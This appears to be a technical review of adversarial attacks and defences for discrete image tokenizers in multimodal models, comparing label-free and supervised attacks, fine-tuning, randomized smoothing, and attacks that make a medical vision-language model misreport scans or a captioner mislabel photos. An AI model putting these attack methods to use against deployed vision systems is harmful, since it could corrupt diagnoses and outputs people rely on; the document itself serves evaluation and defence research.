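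The gains carried over to tasks not used in training. With the tokenizer Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned at 12/255, UniTok-MLLM averaged 40.0% accuracy on three sets of questions about images under attack at 4/255, compared with 6.4% with the original tokenizer. Its clean accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.5%. The example attacks that steered captions also failed on the fine-tuned tokenizers, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues show only a handful of these and give no success rate.

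#### Compared with training the whole model

The usual alternative is end-to-end supervised adversarial training. Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a ViT classifier on top of TiTok and trained the encoder, codebook and classifier together on Imagenette images attacked at 4/255. This model kept 79.4% accuracy on Imagenette at 2/255. Their tokenizers fine-tuned without labels at 8/255 kept 64.4% when the training images came from ImageNet and 67.0% when they came from CC3M, a captioned dataset almost three times as large.

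The order reversed when Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the tokenizers into FuseLIP. The end-to-end version scored 15.2% on clean OI-Crop images and 31.8% on clean OI-Pos images, while the label-free versions scored around 60% on both. They attribute this to overfitting to Imagenette. Another, simpler cause is that end-to-end training changes the codebook without a term that keeps an image's tokens the same, while FuseLIP's frozen transformer was trained on the original tokens.

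The smaller differences in this comparison aren't reliable. The label-free scores exactly match scores that the appendix gives for FuseLIP itself. The ImageNet row matches FuseLIP-S and the CC3M row matches FuseLIP-B, so CC3M's apparent advantage comes mostly from the bigger model. For FuseLIP-B alone, the average at 4/255 was 38.3% after training on ImageNet and 37.8% after training on CC3M. A mix-up of this kind is much too small to explain the collapse of the end-to-end tokenizer in FuseLIP.

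Label-free training was also faster, taking 1.17 seconds per image for each training step with TiTok, compared with 2.56 seconds for supervised training of the full FuseLIP-S, because the update goes through 25.8 million parameters instead of 68 million. The time saved would be far greater for a model the size of UniTok-MLLM.

### One tokenizer, two verdicts

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned versions of UniTok with both of their methods. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

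| Training budget | Clean | Label-free attack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 10.5 |
| 8/255 | 58.3 | 61.5 | 23.6 |
| 12/255 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 25.6 |
| 16/255 | 42.3 | 44.2 | 23.6 |

The tokenizer fine-tuned at 4/255 keeps 62.5% accuracy under the label-free attack, the highest of the fine-tuned versions, but 10.5% under the other attack, the lowest. Anyone who tested it only with the label-free attack would conclude that training had nearly solved the problem without reducing clean accuracy.

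The label-free attack seems to have had no effect at small budgets. Three of the scores under attack are higher than the clean accuracy, probably because Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured the two on different images. The version fine-tuned at 12/255 scored exactly 53.0% at both 2/255 and 4/255, as it would if no prediction had changed. The attack does work at larger budgets, and at 16/255 it cut the accuracy of the version fine-tuned at 4/255 to 0.8%.

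The token counts for TiTok are similar. After fine-tuning, the label-free attack changed an average of 0.0 tokens per image in almost every setting, even among attacks that the paper counts as successful. FuseLIP receives only tokens as input, so its answer stays the same if no tokens change. The zeros for successful attacks must therefore come from images that the model already got wrong, or from empty groups. The one exception was FuseLIP-B with the tokenizer fine-tuned at 4/255, where images that fooled the model at a test budget of 4/255 had 105 changed tokens on average.

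Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that fine-tuning worked. It did work against this attack, but the attack missed flips that were possible. With the tokenizer fine-tuned at 4/255, AutoAttack at 2/255 cut FuseLIP-B's accuracy on Imagenette from 91.8% to 63.6%, and each image it fooled must have had at least one changed token. An average of 0.0 over 500 images also means fewer than 25 flips among 64,000 tokens, and with that many embeddings, some ought to lie very close to a border by chance. The attack's search may have stalled near its starting point.

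Earlier work on thermometer encoding made the same mistake, as the defence looked robust under the attack that its developers had used in training. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in medical tokenizers, where an encoder-only fine-tune resisted its own family of attacks but collapsed under an end-to-end one. A label-free attack can reveal that a tokenizer is fragile and generate training images with little compute, but it is a poor test of whether the trained tokenizer is robust.

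### Does the codebook add anything?

Fine-tuning clearly made the tokenizers more robust, but to tell whether the codebook helped, we need to know how a continuous encoder does after the same training. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their method from work on such an encoder. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with FARE, which applies the same objective to CLIP's single image embedding and also needs no labels. FARE avoids the overfitting that *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes in TeCoA, the supervised method that supplied DEFEAT's weights. After training at 4/255, CLIP's clean accuracy on a set of car models was 37.9% with TeCoA and 63.8% with FARE, compared with 77.9% for the original.

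Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list the best supervised ImageNet models. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Codebook | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, fine-tuned at 4/255 | Yes | No labels | 66.9 | 31.9 | 10.5 |
| UniTok, fine-tuned at 8/255 | Yes | No labels | 58.3 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
| CLIP with FARE, 4/255 | No | No labels | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 |
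| CLIP with TeCoA, 4/255 | No | ImageNet labels | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 |
| ViT-B, convolutional first layers | No | ImageNet labels | 76.3 | – | 54.7 |
| Swin-L (MIMIR) | No | ImageNet labels | 78.6 | – | 59.7 |

The Swin-L ranks highest among RobustBench's downloadable models, and *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of up to 64% at this budget. Even a small ViT with 22.8 million parameters does much better than UniTok. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* measured one on 1,000 ImageNet images and found 73.4% clean accuracy and 49.5% under AutoAttack. These supervised models have an easier job, though, because they were trained on ImageNet labels and can only classify images into those classes, so FARE is the fair comparison.

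The CLIP encoder trained with FARE beats every fine-tuned UniTok in all three columns. At the same training budget, it classifies three times as many images correctly under attack at 4/255. However, the two models learned from different data, FARE had two epochs to UniTok's one, and Schlarmann and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks on CLIP, which can only raise its measured robustness. The two missing attacks are unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points, but differences in pretraining could explain much of it. The comparison gives no sign that a codebook helps.

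The result is reversed on question answering. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, the language model LLaVA with the FARE encoder scored 68.3% on clean images, and UniTok-MLLM with the tokenizer fine-tuned at 4/255 scored 67.4%. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA kept 30.5% and UniTok-MLLM kept 44.4%. The codebook might explain some of this gap, but the attack on UniTok-MLLM was probably also weaker. Among the undefended models, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP fell to 0.0% under attack, while UniTok-MLLM with its original tokenizer kept 8.5%, even though the original UniTok loses all its accuracy as a classifier. The attack was perhaps weaker because its gradients had to get through both a lookup and a different language model.

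The geometry gives reasons to expect either result. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that when an encoder's embedding moves by some distance, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most twice that distance divided by the embedding's length. If the embedding has length 10 and an attack shifts it by 0.5, no class score can change by more than 0.1. The limit on damage to a continuous encoder is therefore proportional to the shift.

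A codebook has no such guarantee, because its output jumps at the borders between codes. Fine-tuning makes most shifts smaller, which should help the lookup erase more of them, but embeddings that start near a border can still switch codes. Finding out which effect is larger requires training the same encoder in the same way with and without the lookup.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues didn't run that experiment, but they could have come close by using the nearly matched models from the FuseLIP paper. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FuseLIP alongside baselines with continuous image encoders, on the same data and at similar sizes (62.3 million parameters in the smallest baseline and 68.0 million in FuseLIP-S). The match isn't perfect, since FuseLIP's tokenizer, TiTok, learned to rebuild images and stayed frozen, while the baselines' encoders learned from captions. Attacking both kinds of model,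 before and after the same fine-tuning, would still reveal much more about the codebook's effect than any comparison between UniTok and CLIP. Only FuseLIP has gone through this test.

The RobustBench leaderboard won't by itself settle whether codebook bottlenecks are a robust defence. Croce and colleagues accept only defences whose gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, and a hard codebook lookup breaks that rule. They do invite adaptive evaluations of models already listed.

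### Attacks still to try

Some of the robust accuracies for the fine-tuned tokenizers may be loose upper bounds, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues used straight-through gradients throughout and didn't try a soft relaxation of the lookup.

The omission matters more after fine-tuning. An attack on the original encoder moves embeddings so far that they cross borders in almost any direction, so even a crude gradient can bring accuracy to zero. A fine-tuned encoder allows only short moves, so the attacker has to aim at nearby borders, which a soft relaxation can do but a straight-through gradient can't. AutoAttack's gradient-free part partly compensates for a bad gradient, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on the classification tasks.

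FuseLIP adds a further complication because its transformer receives a learned vector for the code's index, from a separate table, instead of the code itself. Treating the lookup as the identity function therefore doesn't specify how to carry a gradient from that vector back to the embedding. An attacker has to choose a rule, such as averaging the table's vectors with weights based on distances between codes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't describe their rule. Their attack broke the original FuseLIP, but the rule may not be good enough to find the worst case for the fine-tuned versions.

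## How the damage depends on what reads the tokens: medical image tokenizers

When two models read the same tokenizer's codes, a perturbation that ruins one model's output may barely affect the other's. Loughzali and colleagues call this path-dependence. They studied it in medical imaging, where a system may decode the tokens back into a picture and classify that, classify the tokens directly, or pass them to a language model that answers questions about the scan.

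### Tokenizers, data and attacks

On the reconstruction path, the tokenizer's decoder rebuilds the image from its codes, and an ordinary classifier takes the rebuilt image as input. Mao, Chen and colleagues used the same arrangement when they kept a VQ-GAN in front of their classifiers at test time. The token path has no decoder, and a linear probe (a single trained layer on top of a frozen network) makes the diagnosis from the quantised features.

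Loughzali and colleagues compared four tokenizers:

- LlamaGen VQ-16 has one codebook of 16,384 codes, each with eight numbers. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, trained it only to rebuild ImageNet photographs.
- An FSQ tokenizer has no learned codebook.
- UniTok, with its eight codebooks, is one of the tokenizers that Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked.
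- MedITok has the same architecture as UniTok. Ma, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding*, started from UniTok's encoder weights and continued training on 33.4 million medical images and 2.4 million image-text pairs.

The test images were chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), photographs of the retina (diabetic retinopathy that needs a referral, or not) and close-up photographs of skin lesions (malignant or benign). Each dataset supplied 256 images, half from each class. The metric is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every diseased image scores lower than every healthy one.

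All the attacks use 50 steps of PGD but have different objectives:

- The supervised attack knows the correct diagnosis. It raises the classifier's loss on the rebuilt image, with a gradient that runs back through the decoder, the lookup and the encoder.
- The label-free attack needs only the tokenizer's weights. It pushes each embedding towards the border with the nearest rival code and then past it, and its objective keeps rising as the embedding goes further.
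- The control attack has the same objective, except that it stops rising once the token has flipped.

For FSQ, rounding thresholds take the place of the borders.

Loughzali and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, so their budget of 2/255 is 1/255 by the usual convention. However, some captions in their appendix describe the same results as already using the usual convention, which would make the conversion unnecessary. The budgets below are on their scale. Their step size of 0.01 is larger than the entire budget at 2/255, so pixel values mostly jump between the two ends of the allowed range. Smaller steps might do more damage.

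### Each attack damages the path it aims at

The table gives AUC at 2/255, averaged over the three datasets, and the percentage of tokens that each attack flipped.

| Tokenizer | Measure | No attack | Supervised | Label-free | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | Reconstruction path | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| | Token path | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 | 0.864 |
| | Tokens flipped | – | 85.0 | 98.0 | 96.7 |
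| MedITok | Reconstruction path | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.951 |
| | Token path | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 | 0.868 |
| | Tokens flipped | – | 81.3 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| UniTok | Reconstruction path | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.939 |
| | Token path | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 | 0.886 |
| | Tokens flipped | – | 83.4 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| FSQ | Reconstruction path | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| | Token path | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.764 |
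| | Tokens flipped | – | 43.7 | 80.6 | 96.5 |

The supervised attack cut AUC on the reconstruction path to 0.013 or less for every tokenizer. Attacking the classifiers directly, without a tokenizer, gave an AUC of 0.00, so rebuilding the image from codes provided almost no protection. On the token path, AUC for the same perturbed images was still 0.74 to 0.78.

The label-free attack had the opposite effect on MedITok, cutting AUC on the token path from 0.919 to 0.239 while leaving the reconstruction path at 0.923. If it had only scrambled the features, AUC would have been near 0.5. An AUC of 0.239 means diseased images mostly ranked below healthy ones, probably because pushing an image away from its own clean features tends to move it towards the other class.

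These results don't show that the token path resists supervised attacks. Both supervised attacks in this comparison, one through the tokenizer and one directly on the classifier, raised the image classifier's loss, and neither used a gradient through the probe. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran AutoAttack on UniTok's own zero-shot classifier, its ImageNet accuracy fell to zero. They also saw the opposite split in a few examples, where a supervised attack on UniTok's classifier changed the predicted class, but the image decoded from the attacked tokens still looked like the original and got the right label. In both studies, the supervised attack broke the model whose loss it raised and often did little harm to the other.

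The label-free attack also damages the reconstruction path. At 8/255, MedITok's AUC on that path fell to 0.626 on the X-rays and 0.607 on the skin lesions.

Medical training didn't make MedITok more robust. It had the best clean score on the token path but lost 74% of it under attack, while UniTok lost 21%. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the two tokenizers differ in more than their training data. UniTok learned to rebuild images and match captions at the same time, whereas Ma and colleagues trained MedITok in two stages and aligned it with the features of another medical model.

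### Why nearly every token can change without harm

The control attack flipped 99.3% of MedITok's tokens but lowered AUC on the token path only to 0.868. The label-free attack flipped 98.6% and lowered it to 0.239. The AUCs differed because the embeddings ended up in different places.

Suppose the codes are at 0, 2, 4 and 6 on a line, and an embedding starts at 0.6. The control attack gains nothing by pushing it further than just past 1, where the code changes from 0 to 2. The label-free attack might push it to 5.2, where the code is 6. Both attacks flip the token, but the first changes the probe's input by 2 and the second changes it by 6. Neighbouring codes often represent similar content, so the smaller change is usually harmless.

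The measurements mostly fit this picture. MedITok's embeddings moved an average distance of 50.2 under the label-free attack and 21.6 under the control. The supervised attack on FSQ flipped fewer than half of the tokens but reduced AUC on the reconstruction path to zero. The number of flipped tokens is therefore a very poor measure of the damage.

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that displacement past the border causes the harm. Any such effect must be indirect, because the probe and the decoder receive only the embedding's code. The distance between the old and new codes would be a more direct measure, and their results suggest that the embedding's displacement is an imperfect substitute. At 0.5/255, the label-free attack moved MedITok's embeddings by 16.2 on average and left AUC at 0.827. At 2/255, the control moved them further, by 21.6, but left AUC higher, at 0.868. The gap in AUC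 is small enough to be noise, but if displacement alone determined the harm, AUC would have been lower under the control.

Displacement is particularly misleading for VQ-16, whose lookup compares only the directions of vectors because Sun and colleagues scale them all to the same length. If an embedding moves from (3, 0) to (30, 0), its displacement is 27 but its code stays the same. Loughzali and colleagues acknowledge that their attack calculated VQ-16's margins without this scaling. The attack may therefore have used some of its budget on movement that the lookup ignores, so the small loss on VQ-16's token path may overstate the tokenizer's robustness.

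FSQ doesn't show the split between the two attacks. The control moved its embeddings almost as far as the label-free attack (1.66 against 1.82) and did about as much damage. Rounding to evenly spaced levels also prevents a short move from causing a long jump, which may explain why FSQ lost only 0.09 on average on the token path. The loss was larger on the retinal photographs, with a drop from 0.954 to 0.730.

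### Questions to a medical language model

LLaVA-Med is a language model that answers questions about medical images. Loughzali and colleagues used the label-free attack unchanged on a version with MedITok as its image encoder, so the attacker needed neither the question nor the language model's weights. They took 20 images from each dataset and asked the model to identify the scan type, the body part and the diagnosis for each.

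The table covers the 99 questions about scan type and body part that the model answered correctly on clean images. The random perturbations have the same ℓ∞ size as the attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Budget | Label-free: flipped | Label-free: still correct | Control: flipped | Control: still correct | Random: flipped | Random: still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7 | 59 | 99.5 | 96 | 28.3 | 99 |
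| 4/255 | 99.8 | 13 | 99.9 | 97 | 54.5 | 99 |
| 8/255 | 100.0 | 1 | 100.0 | 98 | 74.6 | 98 |

Under the label-free attack, the flip rate was already close to its maximum at the smallest budget, even though most answers were still correct. As the budget grew, displacement rose from 50.6 to 71.3 and accuracy fell sharply.

The random perturbations directly test the idea that discrete tokens ignore small changes. Noise of at most 2/255 flipped more than a quarter of the tokens, and noise of 8/255 flipped three quarters. The noise did no harm because the codes changed without the image's content changing much. The rates may also make the change in codes look larger than it is. MedITok picks eight codes at each position, and if a position counts as flipped when any of them changes, a rate of 75% requires only about 16% of the individual codes to change.

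Loughzali and colleagues warn that compression, transmission or the scanner could cause the same failures without an attacker. Their random-noise test is evidence against this, since 98% of the answers were unchanged at the largest budget. Real compression artefacts are not random noise, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they would align with the attack's direction.

The diagnostic questions are harder to interpret. LLaVA-Med answered "no" to the pneumonia question on all 20 X-rays, including the 10 with pneumonia, so that question tests nothing. On the retinal photographs, it correctly identified 10 diseased and 7 healthy eyes before the attack. Under the label-free attack at 8/255, it reported disease in 7 of those 10 diseased eyes and in all 7 healthy ones. It also called 14 of 16 skin lesions benign, including all 6 malignant ones it had got right before.

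The attack can therefore make the model report disease that isn't there or miss disease that is, but it doesn't control which error occurs. The attacked model gave nearly the same diagnosis whatever the image showed, so it seems to fall back on a default answer. In the printed examples, it described both a chest X-ray and a retina as an abdominal region showing the liver. Steering it to a chosen diagnosis would probably take a targeted attack, like the one Bhagwatkar and colleagues used to make UniTok-MLLM caption a photograph of a train as a panda.

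### Six defences

Loughzali and colleagues tried four basic defences and two combinations:

- Pixel noise adds Gaussian noise to the image before the tokenizer reads it.
- Quantiser smoothing adds noise at the lookup, repeats the lookup several times and takes a majority vote.
- Encoder fine-tuning trains the encoder to give a clean image and its attacked copy the same codes.
- Decoder fine-tuning trains the decoder to produce plausible images even from attacked codes.
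- The combinations add either quantiser smoothing or decoder fine-tuning to encoder fine-tuning.

The table gives AUC under the label-free attack at 8/255, averaged over the three datasets, with 128 images from each.

| Tokenizer | Path | Clean | No defence | Pixel noise | Quantiser smoothing | Encoder fine-tuning | Decoder fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | Reconstruction | 0.942 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.661 | 0.740 | 0.896 |
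| | Token | 0.871 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.756 | 0.728 |
| MedITok | Reconstruction | 0.947 | 0.697 | 0.889 | 0.719 | 0.720 | 0.869 |
| | Token | 0.913 | 0.104 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| UniTok | Reconstruction | 0.937 | 0.856 | 0.902 | 0.843 | 0.847 | 0.890 |
| | Token | 0.903 | 0.409 | 0.835 | 0.410 | 0.653 | 0.409 |
| FSQ | Reconstruction | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.756 | 0.881 |
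| | Token | 0.786 | 0.596 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.596 |

Loughzali and colleagues report no confidence intervals. By a rough calculation, an AUC of 0.8 on 128 images has a margin of error of about 0.08, or about 0.045 after averaging over three datasets. Many of the differences in the table are smaller than that, but the gains from pixel noise on the token paths of MedITok and UniTok are far larger.

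Decoder fine-tuning did well on the reconstruction path, but it can't help the token path because the probe reads the features before they reach the decoder. Fine-tuning both the encoder and the decoder gave roughly the same reconstruction scores as fine-tuning the decoder alone, and the same token scores as fine-tuning the encoder alone.

#### Pixel noise

Pixel noise looks like the best defence for MedITok and UniTok, but the test used perturbations computed for the undefended tokenizer, with the noise added afterwards. Loughzali and colleagues describe adaptive tests for all their defences, but the main text and appendix report adaptive results only for the fine-tuned tokenizers, not for pixel noise.

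The missing attack is EOT, which would average the label-free gradient over noisy copies of the image. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to break random resizing and padding. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their own attacks that adding randomness to a defence without a principled reason rarely helps.

There is a principled way to use pixel noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an image and return the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least p_A and every other answer has probability at most p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

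R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the network, so it would cover a tokenizer and everything behind it. It is modest in size, though. An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 on the usual scale allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74 in a 256 × 256 colour image, and Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0 and 19% at 2.0.

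#### Noise at the quantiser

Loughzali and colleagues report a certificate for only one of the six defences, quantiser smoothing. It uses the same formula, but the noise is added at the lookup, so R is a distance between embeddings, whereas attackers change pixels. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) showed in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* that the radius in pixels is R/L, where L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. They built encoders from special layers that keep L at 1. Ordinary tokenizers don't limit L in this way, so a radius around the embedding guarantees nothing about the image.

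The radius is also very small. Loughzali and colleagues used 100 noisy draws per certificate. Even if all 100 agree, their confidence level allows a lower bound on p_A of at most 0.933, which gives R ≈ 1.5σ. The largest fixed noise level they tried was σ = 0.1, for a radius of about 0.15. If that radius and the embedding distances are on the same scale, the label-free attack at 2/255 moved MedITok's embeddings more than 300 times as far.

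Smoothing failed in practice for the same reason. Small noise changes the code only when an embedding is close to a border, and the attack leaves embeddings far beyond the border, so the votes agree on the wrong code. Under the supervised attack at 8/255, AUC on the reconstruction path was 0.000 on every tokenizer. Against attacks aimed at the borders, the defended tokenizers kept 73% to 94% of clean AUC, which Loughzali and colleagues credit to the defence, but the table shows that the undefended tokenizers did about as well, and VQ-16 did better without it.

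A certificate also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. FSQ received certificates on at least 98% of the X-rays and retinal photographs, but its accuracy was exactly 0.500. A model that gave every image the same diagnosis would be perfectly stable and would have that same accuracy on a balanced dataset.

#### Fine-tuning under adaptive attacks

Loughzali and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned tokenizers with BPDA, using a straight-through gradient for the codebook lookup and the classifier's loss on the reconstructed image. AUC on the reconstruction path fell to about zero whether the encoder, the decoder or both had been fine-tuned, except with FSQ, where it ranged from 0.014 to 0.781 on the retinal and skin images.

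They attribute the earlier scores to gradient obfuscation. A simpler explanation is that the earlier attack had a different target. Even at 8/255, the label-free attack did far less damage to the reconstruction path than the supervised attack at 2/255. BPDA is essentially that supervised attack run on the new weights. The straight-through gradient worked well, so gradient obfuscation in the fine-tuned models wasn't blocking it.

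Encoder fine-tuning also failed against a Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation that makes a wrong class score higher than the right one. The fine-tuned encoders' average AUC was about zero on the tokenizers with learned codebooks and 0.23 to 0.26 on FSQ, compared with 0.80 to 0.915 against the attack objective used in training. Those higher averages can't apply to MedITok's token path, where fine-tuning raised AUC only from 0.104 to 0.125.

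This looks much worse than the results of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, whose fine-tuning raised UniTok's ImageNet accuracy from 0.0% to 40.3% under AutoAttack at 2/255 on the usual scale. The training differed enormously:

| | Loughzali and colleagues | Bhagwatkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 128 per dataset | All of ImageNet's training set |
| Perturbations | Computed once, in advance | Computed afresh at every update |
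| Objective | Same code as the clean image | Embedding close to the original encoder's |
| Adaptive test | Through the decoder and an image classifier | Through a classifier that reads the tokens |

Loughzali and colleagues allowed 40 passes over 128 images in batches of 32, which gives an encoder at most about 160 updates. Another weakness is that the perturbations were computed in advance, so the encoder learns to handle a fixed set of changes while an attacker can look for new ones. Two of the fine-tuned encoders were so badly damaged that the researchers excluded them from the analysis of image quality.

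The collapse is therefore good evidence against fine-tuning on a small set of stored attacks, but weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. The studies also tested different paths. Bhagwatkar and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for a classifier that reads rebuilt images, and Loughzali and colleagues did not run a supervised attack through the probe. An encoder trained at the larger scale might still fail on the reconstruction path, where an attacker can also exploit the decoder and the image classifier, neither of which the fine-tuning changes.
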